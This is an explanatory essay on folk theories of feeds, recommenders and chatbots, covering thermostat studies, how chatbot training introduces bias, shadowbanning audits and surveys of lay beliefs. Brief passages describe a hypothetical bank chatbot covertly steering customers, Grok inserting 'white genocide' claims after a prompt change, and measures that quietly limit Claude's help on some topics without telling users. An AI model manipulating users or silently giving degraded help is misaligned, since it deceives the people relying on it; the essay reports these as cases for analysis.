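# Folk theories of chatbot bias and calibrated trust

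## Folk theories, chatbots and the ways an answer can be biased

Most people who use a social media feed, a music service or a chatbot have some idea of why it shows or says what it does. They may suppose that a feed hides posts with links, or that a chatbot hedges because its maker fears lawsuits. Researchers call these ideas folk theories, meaning non-experts' informal explanations of how a system works and why it produces the outcomes it does. Users rely on folk theories because they cannot look inside the system, and these theories affect how much they trust it. Researchers call that trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is for the task at hand. Judging the match takes some knowledge of how the system produces its output, especially how bias could get into it.

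### Kempton's thermostats

An early study of folk theories, Kempton's *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), focused on thermostats because people adjust them often and nobody has to study them at school. Kempton called a theory "folk" if a social group shares it and its members learn it from everyday experience or from each other. He called it a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. He contrasted folk theories with the institutionalised theories that specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

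Kempton interviewed people in Michigan and found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but doesn't heat the room faster. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap or a gas pedal, so turning it further produces more heat. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct and the valve theory wrong. Kempton roughly estimated, from a dozen of his own informants and two small outside studies, that a quarter to a half of Americans hold at least part of the valve theory.

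The valve theory nonetheless leads people to do several sensible things. Its holders turn the heat up in cold weather, which helps in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold despite the thermostat. They also set the dial high when they come into a cold house. The air warms no faster, but while their clothes and the walls are still cold, they need warmer air than usual to feel comfortable, so it makes sense to overshoot and then turn the dial back. They also correctly expect a lower setting at night to save fuel, because a cooler house loses less heat to the outside. One informant told Kempton that her husband, reasoning from the more accurate feedback theory, wrongly insisted that reheating the house used up all the fuel saved overnight.

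The valve theory encourages constant fiddling, and anyone who forgets to turn the dial back down wastes energy. Bill, the informant who explained the theory most fully, could not use it to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off by itself at night. Under questioning he worked out a partial feedback theory for that one house, but seven months later he told Kempton he had forgotten it. The evidence that these theories affect behaviour is weaker than the interview evidence that people hold them. Kempton's thermostat recordings came from New Jersey homes whose occupants he had not interviewed, and he granted that frequent changes could equally come from a domestic quarrel over the temperature. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British study, also found people whose accounts fitted the feedback theory, along with other inaccurate ideas about the heating system.

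The valve theory of thermostats works well enough because its users want a warm room and can feel whether they have one. A person who believes that a company has ordered its chatbot to slant its answers has no such check, because the next answer will neither confirm nor correct the belief. So the thermostat example shows that a false folk theory can be useful, but it gives little reason to expect that false theories of bias usually are.

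### Mental models and the feeling of understanding

Psychologists use a related term, "mental model". Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, distinguished a system from two models of it. Designers, teachers and scientists construct a conceptual model, which should be accurate, consistent and complete. Users form a mental model through use, and it "need not be technically accurate" so long as it works. Norman watched people press the CLEAR key on a calculator several times, even on calculators that did not require it. The habit took little effort and spared them from having to remember which calculators did. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, adds that people can "run" a mental model, trying out actions in their heads before choosing one.

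Mental models and folk theories overlap, and Kempton listed mental models among the concepts related to folk theory. For bias, the important difference is their scope. A mental model is mainly a way to predict a system's behaviour. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that folk theories also include beliefs about the motives of the people who built the system, for example that the platform's goals conflict with the user's. Someone with an accurate mental model may predict that a chatbot will decline to say which of two candidates is better, but have a false folk theory that a government order is the reason.

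People are also poor judges of how much they understand, so a user's confidence or modesty is not a good guide to what they know about a chatbot. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002, in experiments described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024). Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of four, and then rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and they fell more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that it probably occurs because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Bill made the opposite mistake when he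 called himself ignorant despite having a detailed theory.

### What the systems do

A feed is a stream of posts that a platform selects and orders for each user. According to Popowski and colleagues, most large platforms rank posts to get some mix of likes, shares, comments, views and time spent looking, and they boost newer posts. A recommender similarly ranks items such as videos, songs or products by predicted interest. Both select from existing items, so a slant in them lies in which items appear and how high they rank. A chatbot composes new text, so a slant can lie in the facts it chooses, its wording or what it declines to discuss.

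Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should introduce rent control. Pretraining, the first stage of training, already shapes the answer. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, with "strong English coverage". The sources include the web archive Common Crawl, material from partners, some users' conversations with ChatGPT, and text generated by earlier OpenAI models. At this stage, a model might continue the question about rent control with an essay or, just as easily, with another question.

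Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample instructions with good responses. Then they have people compare answers, and often train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and score answers automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes both paid workers who select preferred answers and training towards values that the company has written down in a "constitution". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the rule that this training approximates:

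new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose, for illustration, that the pretrained model is twice as likely to open its answer with "Economists" as with "Tenants". If the reward makes the exponential factor four times as large for "Tenants", the ratio changes from 2:1 to 1:2. If the reward is the same for both openings, the ratio stays 2:1. Pretraining therefore keeps its influence wherever answers are rated equally. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) makes the related point that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not a removable filter over a neutral core.

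The company then builds the model into a product. The model receives a system prompt before the user's question. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the operator can change without retraining the model. In the system card for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Anthropic reported weaker handling of conversations about suicide and some child safety matters, and said that changes to the system prompt on its own site had largely resolved these problems. Changes to the prompt can also do harm. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the prompt. Many products also search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input, so those pages influence the answer too. Safeguards can also change which model answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says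 that many cybersecurity and biology queries go to less capable models once a safeguard flags them.

The last step is sampling, in which a separate procedure uses the model's probabilities to draw a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the procedure picks a token other than the most likely one. Since each token affects all later ones, two people who ask the same question about rent control can get answers with different emphases. Researchers therefore collect many answers to the same question. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) put each political statement to a model in six wordings under 12 instructions, and repeated each combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

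### Where bias can enter

Sampling adds scatter without a direction of its own. The other stages can each tilt the answers.

| Route | Deliberate or by-product | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of text in pretraining | Mostly a by-product of what is on the web and of filtering for quality | Many companies, because their text is similar |
| Propaganda that outsiders plant in web text | Deliberate on the outsiders' part, unintended by the developer | Any company that collects the text |
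| Written principles for fine-tuning | Deliberate | One company |
| Raters' tastes and the reward model's own leanings | By-product | One company, or all who build on the same base model |
| System prompt | Deliberate, though its side effects may not be | One company's product, from the moment of the change |
| Retrieved web pages | By-product of search ranking, unless someone games it | Products that draw on the same sources |
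| Safeguards and switching between models | Deliberate | One company |

The first row has good support. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training text of three model families whose data do not overlap. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in pretraining text, and between 4.5 and 6.3 to one in the much smaller fine-tuning sets, which only one family had published. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the pretraining collections correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, so a tilt from this source would show up in competing products even if their makers did not coordinate. The models' own stances correlated with those in their training text at 0.88 on average, and most models already leaned the same way before fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues note that a correlation does not show that changing the text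 would change the model.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked seven small open models, before and after fine-tuning, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents such as the shooting down of an aircraft. Before fine-tuning, six of the seven were close to neutral. Afterwards, six had shifted in the direction one would expect from the maker's home country or region. The largest shift was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose score for China went from −0.15 to +2.91 in log-odds, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The Qwen result is firmer than the general pattern, because the other Chinese models ended near neutral or slightly against China, and a split as lopsided as six to one would occur by chance one time in eight.

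These findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Opinions on welfare or migration are common in ordinary web text, while verdicts on border incidents between named countries are rarer and may develop later in training. Bladon and Bent also concede that a pretrained model may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't reveal. The stage at which a bias appears seems to depend on the subject.

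Knowing the stage of training at which a bias arose also doesn't show whether anyone intended it. Christian and colleagues report that when a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favoured versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Nobody chose that difference, and it would pass into any chatbot that either model helped to train. Qwen's shift arose during Alibaba's fine-tuning, but comparing the model before and after cannot show whether the cause was an instruction from management, the raters' habits or the source of the sample answers. Corrections can also have unintended effects. Anthropic found less flattery in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor, but slightly more replies that were excessively discouraging or moralising,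 as one would expect if training had overcorrected slightly.

### Bias, error and manipulation

Users often confuse these three complaints, though they call for different evidence. Bias is a systematic tilt over many outputs, relative to a stated standard. Qwen's answers about China are an example. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' names and roles, and by that standard an even-handed model should score near zero. There is rarely such a clear standard for politics within a country. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI has called political bias in language models an open research problem. The industry has no agreed definition of it. Ceron and colleagues call what they measure "stances" because "bias" suggests something that needs correcting.

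An error is a wrong output, and checking a single reply against a reliable reference is enough to establish one. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 made false factual claims slightly more often than the model before it, although Opus 5 was more accurate overall. Errors amount to bias only if they tend in the same direction.

Manipulation is influencing a person's beliefs or choices by hiding the aim or bypassing the person's judgement. For example, a bank could instruct its chatbot to steer customers towards the bank's own loans while presenting itself as a neutral adviser. Every sentence the chatbot produces could be true, so checking facts would not reveal the manipulation. The evidence that would prove it is in the instructions, which customers do not see.

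Some cases fall between these categories. In June 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a passage in Anthropic's system card about measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about building frontier language models. The measures were deliberate and specific to one company, and they made the quality of help vary by topic. Anthropic had disclosed them in a public 319-page document, but users would get no notice during a conversation. Whether that counts as hiding the aim depends on whether publication somewhere is enough or the person affected has to be told at the time.

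## How people explain feeds and recommenders

Many Facebook users did not know that Facebook selected the posts in their feeds, although the company never kept this secret. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami, Aimee Rickman and colleagues showed 40 users everything their friends had posted next to the posts that Facebook had chosen to display. Only 37.5% had been aware of any filtering, according to *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020). Some had assumed that their friends had chosen not to share the missing posts with them, and some were angry to learn what they had missed from close friends and family. When Eslami's team contacted the participants two to six months later, they were about as satisfied with Facebook as before and felt more in control of it.

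The percentage comes from 40 people and is more than ten years old, so it is weak evidence of awareness today. The wrong guesses about friends are more interesting because they show that people who don't know an algorithm exists still explain its effects, and may blame those effects on someone who didn't cause them.

### What the theories contain

In a follow-up paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative displays of their feed, and identified ten folk theories. Some users thought that the feed followed their own likes and comments, others that Facebook tried to balance different kinds of friends or content, and others that the selection was random. Participants who used an interface with "seams", meaning visible hints about what the algorithm was doing, quickly came up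 with theories and made plans based on them. That is useful to a designer, but it also means that some of the ten theories may have been only minutes old when the researchers recorded them.

Outside the laboratory, people's theories are often much vaguer. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ordered by an algorithm. Users protested under #RIPTwitter, and DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) collected 102,827 of their tweets for *Algorithms ruin everything*. They coded 10,050 by hand and trained software to classify the rest. In the hand-coded set, 68% of tweets were negative and only 77 were positive. Only 23% expressed any theory of the algorithm, and about a third of those theories named something it might select for, such as popularity, relevance to the user or Twitter's own priorities. The others treated the algorithm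 as an outside force that would change the timeline somehow, as in the tweet that gave the paper its title.

DeVito and his co-authors call the news report false. That is a little harsh, since Twitter did begin to put selected tweets at the top of the timeline within days, at first only for users who opted in. More usefully, they found that people's beliefs about Twitter's motives were related to their beliefs about how the feed would work. When people accused Twitter of a cash grab and also offered a theory, about two thirds of the theories were that users would see whatever Twitter wanted them to see.

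People can often say what a system resembles even when they can't describe how it works, so *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter from 3,375 people. A second survey, of 1,547 people, grouped the metaphors using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together. A third survey, of 1,597 people, repeated the grouping. The result was four folk theories: the rational assistant, the transparent platform, the unwanted observer and the corporate black box. These theories describe a relationship with a company at least as much as a way of ranking posts, and the last two express a distrust that doesn't depend on seeing any ranking decision.

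Studies of recommenders have found a similar mixture. For *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020), Ignacio Siles and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Costa Rica, held focus groups and asked participants to draw how the service worked. Some pictured Spotify as a social being that could recommend music because it watched them. Others pictured a machine they had to train. Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 YouTube viewers aged 37 to 60 in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany, none with formal training in computing. These viewers generally knew that YouTube used an algorithm to recommend videos, and they attributed the recommendations to their own past actions, other users, the algorithm and the company's policies.

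Some folk theories about TikTok concern users' identities. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Nadia Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 US users, some of whom believed that the platform suppressed posts connected with race, body size, disability or sexuality. These users changed what they posted and how they interacted with other people's videos to resist that suppression. The interviews cannot establish how common the belief is, and they were not meant to test whether it is true. The accusation is much more serious than a wrong guess about hashtags, and the discussion of shadowbanning below covers some outside evidence on it.

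### How the theories form

In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) give the most detailed account of where such ideas come from. They interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, aged 19 to 25, from around one US university. Participants arranged cards to show what they thought determined who saw their posts. They then received cards with factors they had not mentioned and could rearrange all the cards.

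Most participants (89%) drew on their own experience of the platform. One exchange student ruled out location as a factor on Instagram because posts by friends in Singapore did not rank below posts by people nearby in the United States. Another participant noticed that search results for a football tournament seemed to depend on hashtags, started using them, and got more attention from the friends they wanted to reach. This participant then came to believe that hashtags mainly determined how Instagram distributed posts. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that hashtags helped, but the stronger belief did no harm, and the participant never had to correct it.

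Half of the participants combined their own observations with outside information, usually from news articles or friends. Those who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills, and those who favoured outside information all scored below average. Some checked one kind of source against the other before acting. One participant had noticed that strangers' posts appeared when a friend had commented on them, and felt sure of the explanation once a boyfriend, who had got it from a Reddit post, confirmed it. Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence when neither has seen the system and one may be repeating a common belief.

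Participants also filled gaps by reasoning from what the company would want. One thought that Instagram put celebrities and verified accounts at the top because they made money for it, and combined this with half a dozen other factors in a larger theory. Profit is sensible to consider, but it is weak evidence for any particular ranking, because a company can profit from promoting celebrities or from showing people their friends so that they keep coming back.

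DeVito and colleagues classed 60.7% of the theories as malleable and 28.6% as rigid, and could not classify the rest. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations and rejected the new cards or gave them low priority. Some participants who had sounded certain said they were guessing when an interviewer pressed them. The malleable share may be too high, because handing someone a card marked "location" can suggest that location matters. One participant tripled the number of factors in the second round, which could reflect either open-mindedness or politeness.

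Users also have to revise their theories because platforms change. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks with regular prompts and interviews. To show why this group has to pay attention, the paper opens with an imaginary closeted woman who uses tags to keep her posts about queer life out of her family's feeds. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something without telling her. DeVito found that revision depended on how complex a user's theory already was and on the "platform spirit", roughly what the user thinks the platform stands for. Suspicion can therefore reinforce itself, because a user who already thinks a platform is hostile can take a week with little response to their posts as further proof, even though a user who likes the platform might blame a dull post.

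Users also work on theories together. In 2019 Sophie Bishop described "algorithmic gossip" among beauty vloggers on YouTube, who traded explanations and tactics because their income depended on being visible. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the most organised case, Chinese fan clubs for pop stars. Over two years, the researchers observed and interviewed 43 organisers and interviewed 15 ordinary members. The organisers inferred from observation that Weibo's "heat" score, which ranks comments, probably depended on likes, nested replies and the quality of the accounts involved. They wrote tutorials, and members replied to one another in long chains to push a comment up. Organisers guessed that about 10% of a club's followers joined the daily actions, or up to 20% around a big event such as a new album.

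A fan club with thousands of accounts can run tests that one person can't, by changing its behaviour and watching whether a ranking moves. There is also evidence that fans were sometimes right. The South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays in 2023 after fans had used them to lift their idols up the charts, which it would hardly have needed to do if the tactic had failed. But most members follow instructions and have not tested anything, so the number who believe a theory doesn't show how much evidence there is for it.

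A person alone with a personalised feed gets far worse feedback. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. The participants could not clearly connect what they did on a platform with what it showed them next, or with how they felt afterwards.

### How often the theories are right

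Most studies of folk theories do not test whether the theories are correct. Popowski and colleagues point out that these studies are more concerned with what the theories reveal about users' perceptions. DeVito's 2021 paper deliberately does not distinguish real platform changes from imagined ones. This approach is defensible because a false theory affects behaviour as much as a true one, and platforms publish too little for researchers to check users' theories properly. But the beliefs that users report should not be taken as a description of what platforms do.

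Popowski and colleagues got round the secrecy by building their own feeds. Each of 1,250 participants saw political posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked, including some from the very bottom. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers expected people to succeed only when an algorithm met three conditions:

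- Its concept is *available*, meaning that it comes readily to mind.
- It is *compact*, so that a person can hold it as a single idea.
- It is *aligned*, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way.

Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54% of the time otherwise. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met all three and at most 61.6% for the others. The algorithm's complexity mattered little. People could predict a ranking based on a large language model's ratings of how factual each post sounded, although nobody could describe what happens inside the model. They did badly with a ranking based on the share of commas in a post's punctuation, which is easy to compute but which almost nobody thinks of.

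About 8% of participants scored at least 80% on their predictions with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. If an algorithm counts only likes, someone who thinks it also counts replies and retweets will usually pick the right post, because posts with many likes tend to have many replies and retweets too. Such a theory is wrong but useful, like the valve theory of thermostats. The experiment did not test beliefs about anyone's motives.

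Commercial feeds are probably harder to predict than the successful cases here. "Engagement" may be a familiar and compact idea, but users don't know how much weight a platform gives a comment relative to a like, and many platforms add goals unrelated to engagement. Real users also rarely learn which posts were ranked last or whether a prediction was correct. They do have years of exposure, which the participants lacked, but when feedback is ambiguous, that exposure can just as easily make them confident in a mistaken theory.

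### Shadowbanning

"Shadowbanning" means that a platform reduces the visibility of a person's posts without telling them. Whether it happens depends largely on how strictly the word is defined. In 2018 Twitter said it did not shadowban, which it defined as making posts undiscoverable to everyone except their author. Many users mean something milder, such as lower placement in search results or fewer recommendations, and Twitter said in the same announcement that it ranked posts by "bad-faith actors" lower.

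Users are right about the milder meaning. Internal screenshots that Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, gave to journalists in December 2022 included account labels such as "Do Not Amplify" and "Search Blacklist". In December 2019 the German site Netzpolitik published TikTok moderation rules that limited the reach of videos by people whom moderators thought vulnerable to bullying, including disabled, gay and fat users. TikTok acknowledged the policy, called it blunt and temporary, and said it had dropped it. The fear among Karizat's interviewees that TikTok suppressed people because of who they were therefore matched a real policy, though the stated motive was protection. The admission doesn't show whether anything similar happened afterwards.

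Individual users are poor at telling when they have been shadowbanned. The best evidence is from Reddit, which does shadowban some users by hiding all their posts from everyone else. In one Reddit forum, a bot tells anyone who posts whether they are shadowbanned. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 of these checks over ten years and found that the user was actually banned in only 3.4% of them. They also asked 500 users why they had suspected a ban. The most common reason, given by 16%, was getting less of a response than expected, and 10.6% mentioned a post that had disappeared.

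Some of the other 96.6% could have been wrong about a ban but right that something had vanished, because Reddit also removes single posts without notice. Others may have checked out of curiosity. Still, a disappointing response is almost no evidence of a ban on the whole account. Yet in a representative US survey by Gabriel Nicholas in 2022, a drop in engagement was the most common way people concluded that they had been shadowbanned (44%), followed by looking from a second account (42%), which is a much better test.

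Researchers have also tested Twitter accounts from outside the company. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) checked more than 2.5 million profiles for reduced visibility. Twitter had attributed some such cases to a bug, but a random bug should affect users evenly, and the affected accounts clustered among people who interacted with one another. This made the bug explanation statistically unlikely, though clustering alone does not show what Twitter was targeting. Kokil Jaidka and colleagues (2023) repeatedly tested about 25,000 US accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots.

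The claim that a platform suppresses one political side is harder to test. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tracked 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April 2026. The accounts took opposing sides on Donald Trump, on Israel and Palestine, and on US immigration enforcement, although the last topic produced too few videos to support a conclusion. For each topic they compared views per follower on the two sides with a measure called Cliff's delta:

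δ = P(A reaches more than B) − P(B reaches more than A)

Here A is an account picked at random from one side and B an account picked at random from the other, so zero means no difference. If every hourly reading is treated as independent evidence, the usual test puts the odds against chance at more than 10^140 to 1. But the readings aren't independent, because a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next. When Ibrahim and Girmay shuffled the political labels at random, so that no real effect could exist, this method still gave a false positive 95% of the time. With each account counted once, δ was 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel and Palestine, neither distinguishable from zero. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos did get more reactions per view, which fits an enthusiastic audience better than it fits suppression.

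Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that there is no evidence of moderate-to-large suppression. This fairly describes their estimates, but the 95% intervals are wide, with upper ends of about 0.5. A δ of 0.5 would mean that accounts on the favoured side came out ahead in three pairings out of four, a gap that would matter to any creator. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence against a popular kind of proof of suppression than it is evidence that TikTok does not suppress accounts.

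Regulation has focused on requiring platforms to tell users about restrictions. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to give users reasons for restricting the visibility of their posts, including by demotion. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that X (formerly Twitter) had broken this law and data protection rules by restricting the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without a proper explanation. Mekić's suspicion was correct, but he needed a lawsuit to prove it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission asked the public in February 2025 to describe their experiences of shadowbanning and other restrictions. The replies can show the agency who feels wronged, but judging by the Reddit figures, they are a weak guide to who was actually wronged.

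### Phones that listen

Many people also believe that their phone listens to their conversations to target advertisements. In a 2019 Consumer Reports survey, 43% of US smartphone owners thought their phone recorded them when they had not asked it to. The belief is understandable when someone mentions a holiday in Portugal over dinner and sees an advertisement for flights to Lisbon the next morning.

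Direct tests have not found phones secretly recording conversations to target advertisements. In *Panoptispy*, Elleen Pan and colleagues (2018) examined 17,260 Android apps and found none that secretly sent out sound from the microphone. They did find a delivery app sending video of the user's screen to an analytics company, which few people had worried about. However, software, rather than people, operated the apps, and the researchers could have missed speech that an app converted to text before sending it. In 2019, the security company Wandera played pet food advertisements for half an hour a day to phones in one room and left identical phones in a silent room. After three days, it had seen no pet food advertisements on the phones and no difference in data use that would suggest constant recording. The test was small and covered only a few apps, but it directly tested what people describe.

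The companies' own record is mixed. Facebook has denied since 2016 that it uses the microphone to choose advertisements. But in 2023, 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group, an American media company, was offering advertisers a product called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up conversations through phones and other devices. Cox then said that it did not listen to conversations and used data sets from other firms. Its sales material shows only that Cox was willing to claim it listened, and salespeople have reasons to exaggerate. In a settlement made public in January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million over claims that its assistant Siri had recorded people after switching on by accident. Some plaintiffs said they had then seen advertisements for things they had talked about. Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri recordings for marketing.

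Regulators have dealt with narrower uses of the microphone. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission warned 12 app developers about code that could detect inaudible signals in television programmes to work out what people were watching. In 2019 Spain's data protection agency fined the football league La Liga €250,000 over an app that used fans' microphones to find bars showing matches without a licence. The agency said the league had not informed users properly, which the league disputed.

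Apps have used microphones in ways that would surprise phone owners, and assistants have recorded people by mistake, but there is no good evidence that phones routinely record conversations to target advertisements. The coincidences have more ordinary explanations. Advertisers can use a person's location, purchases and browsing, and the friend at dinner may have been looking up flights. People also forget the many conversations that no advertisement followed. The folk theory is right that companies want to know what people are interested in, but wrong about how they find out. As a result, someone may turn off the microphone and feel safe while the tracking that probably produced the advertisement continues.

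### When an explanation makes things worse

Experiments in showing people how a system works have been less encouraging than one might hope. Doing so should correct people's false theories if they hold them because they can't see the system. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, built a program that rated how positive or negative writing was. People wrote about an emotional experience and watched a meter show the rating. In one version, the program also coloured each word to show how it contributed to the rating.

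In a first study with 12 students, the colours helped several who had been confused. One had found the meter untrustworthy, but began to make excuses for its mistakes after seeing that the program scored word by word. Another already had a working theory and became less sure of it after seeing the colours. That student's description of the change became the paper's title. A second study recruited 41 people online and showed the colours to only some of them. Springer and Whittaker measured how far the program's rating was from the writer's own, and how accurate the writer thought the program was. Without colours, the more the program disagreed with writers, the less accurate they thought it was (a correlation of −0.90). With colours, this link almost disappeared (−0.18). Their regression implies that the colours lowered perceived accuracy by about 1.4 points on the rating scale when program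 and writer agreed completely, and raised it when they disagreed by more than about 1.3 points.

The loss of confidence, which Springer and Whittaker treat as a problem for designers, may have been the better reaction. The program did ignore context, and one participant complained that it had counted "thrilled" as very positive in the sentence "I was not thrilled". Learning that a system got the right answer by a crude method is a good reason to trust it less next time. The reassurance seems more worrying than the doubt, because people whose feelings the program had misread became more forgiving once they saw how it worked. The study had 41 participants, who had nothing at stake, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

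René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) gives a related result from a setting where people did care. Students in an online course trusted the grading less when their mark was lower than they expected. A short explanation of the procedure restored their trust, but adding the detailed figures behind the mark lowered it again.

An explanation needs a clearer goal than making people feel better about a system. Suchow and colleagues observe that a platform could reduce suspicions of shadowbanning by declaring that it doesn't do it, without changing how it works. The fall in suspicion would look the same whether the declaration informed people or deceived them. Publishing the whole ranking formula has a different weakness. Popowski and colleagues' results suggest that if the formula had many unrelated parts, most people couldn't use it to predict anything.

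Information about a person's own case avoids some of this. Reddit's bot answers the user's actual question, and the answer can be "yes". X took a step toward this in August 2026 by updating its published code so that users could check their posts for possible restrictions (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Such a check covers only the restrictions on its list, and a user who gets a clean result still has to trust the company that the list is complete.

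## How people explain chatbots

People's theories about chatbots come from much the same places as their theories about feeds, even though a chatbot, unlike a feed, will explain itself to anyone who asks. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople and found that participants built theories by interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what to expect of it, and they affected how participants used it.

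Terms can mislead people who take them literally. "Machine learning", for example, suggests that a chatbot learns from each conversation as it happens. Lin explains that the model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The chatbot seems to remember a user because the product gives the model the earlier part of the conversation, and sometimes notes stored elsewhere. Someone who doesn't know this might think that other users have taught the chatbot their politics by arguing with it. Companies do train later models on some conversations, but they decide when and how.

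People can use a chatbot without learning much about its faults. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic or unfair responses. Participants often failed to find the problems they expected, and on average they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any. Finding no problems is a good reason for more trust only if the search would probably have revealed any that existed. These participants held about two conversations each, far too few to establish bias. Those who did find problems had even less reason to trust the chatbot more.

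### What people think happens when they ask a question

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 US adults. They weighted the sample to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Their own analysis focused on attitudes to AI, but *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) used their published data to examine beliefs about how it works. When asked what AI does when it responds to a prompt, 45% of respondents chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the best answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer.

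Inexperience does not seem to explain the result. Although 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot, regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% choosing the database. Users were also no more likely than non-users to know that AI "hallucination" means making things up (49% against 52%).

Some of the answers scored as wrong are partly right. Many chatbots do look things up on the web before answering. Asked separately how AI learns to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written rules and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. But developers do write principles and system prompts, and people do write sample answers for fine-tuning. Correct answers are also weak evidence of what people believe about bias. Someone who knows that a model predicts words can still believe that its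 predictions are neutral, or that its owner has rigged them. Mishra suspects that the database theory leads people to trust chatbots too much, which is plausible, but these questions did not test it.

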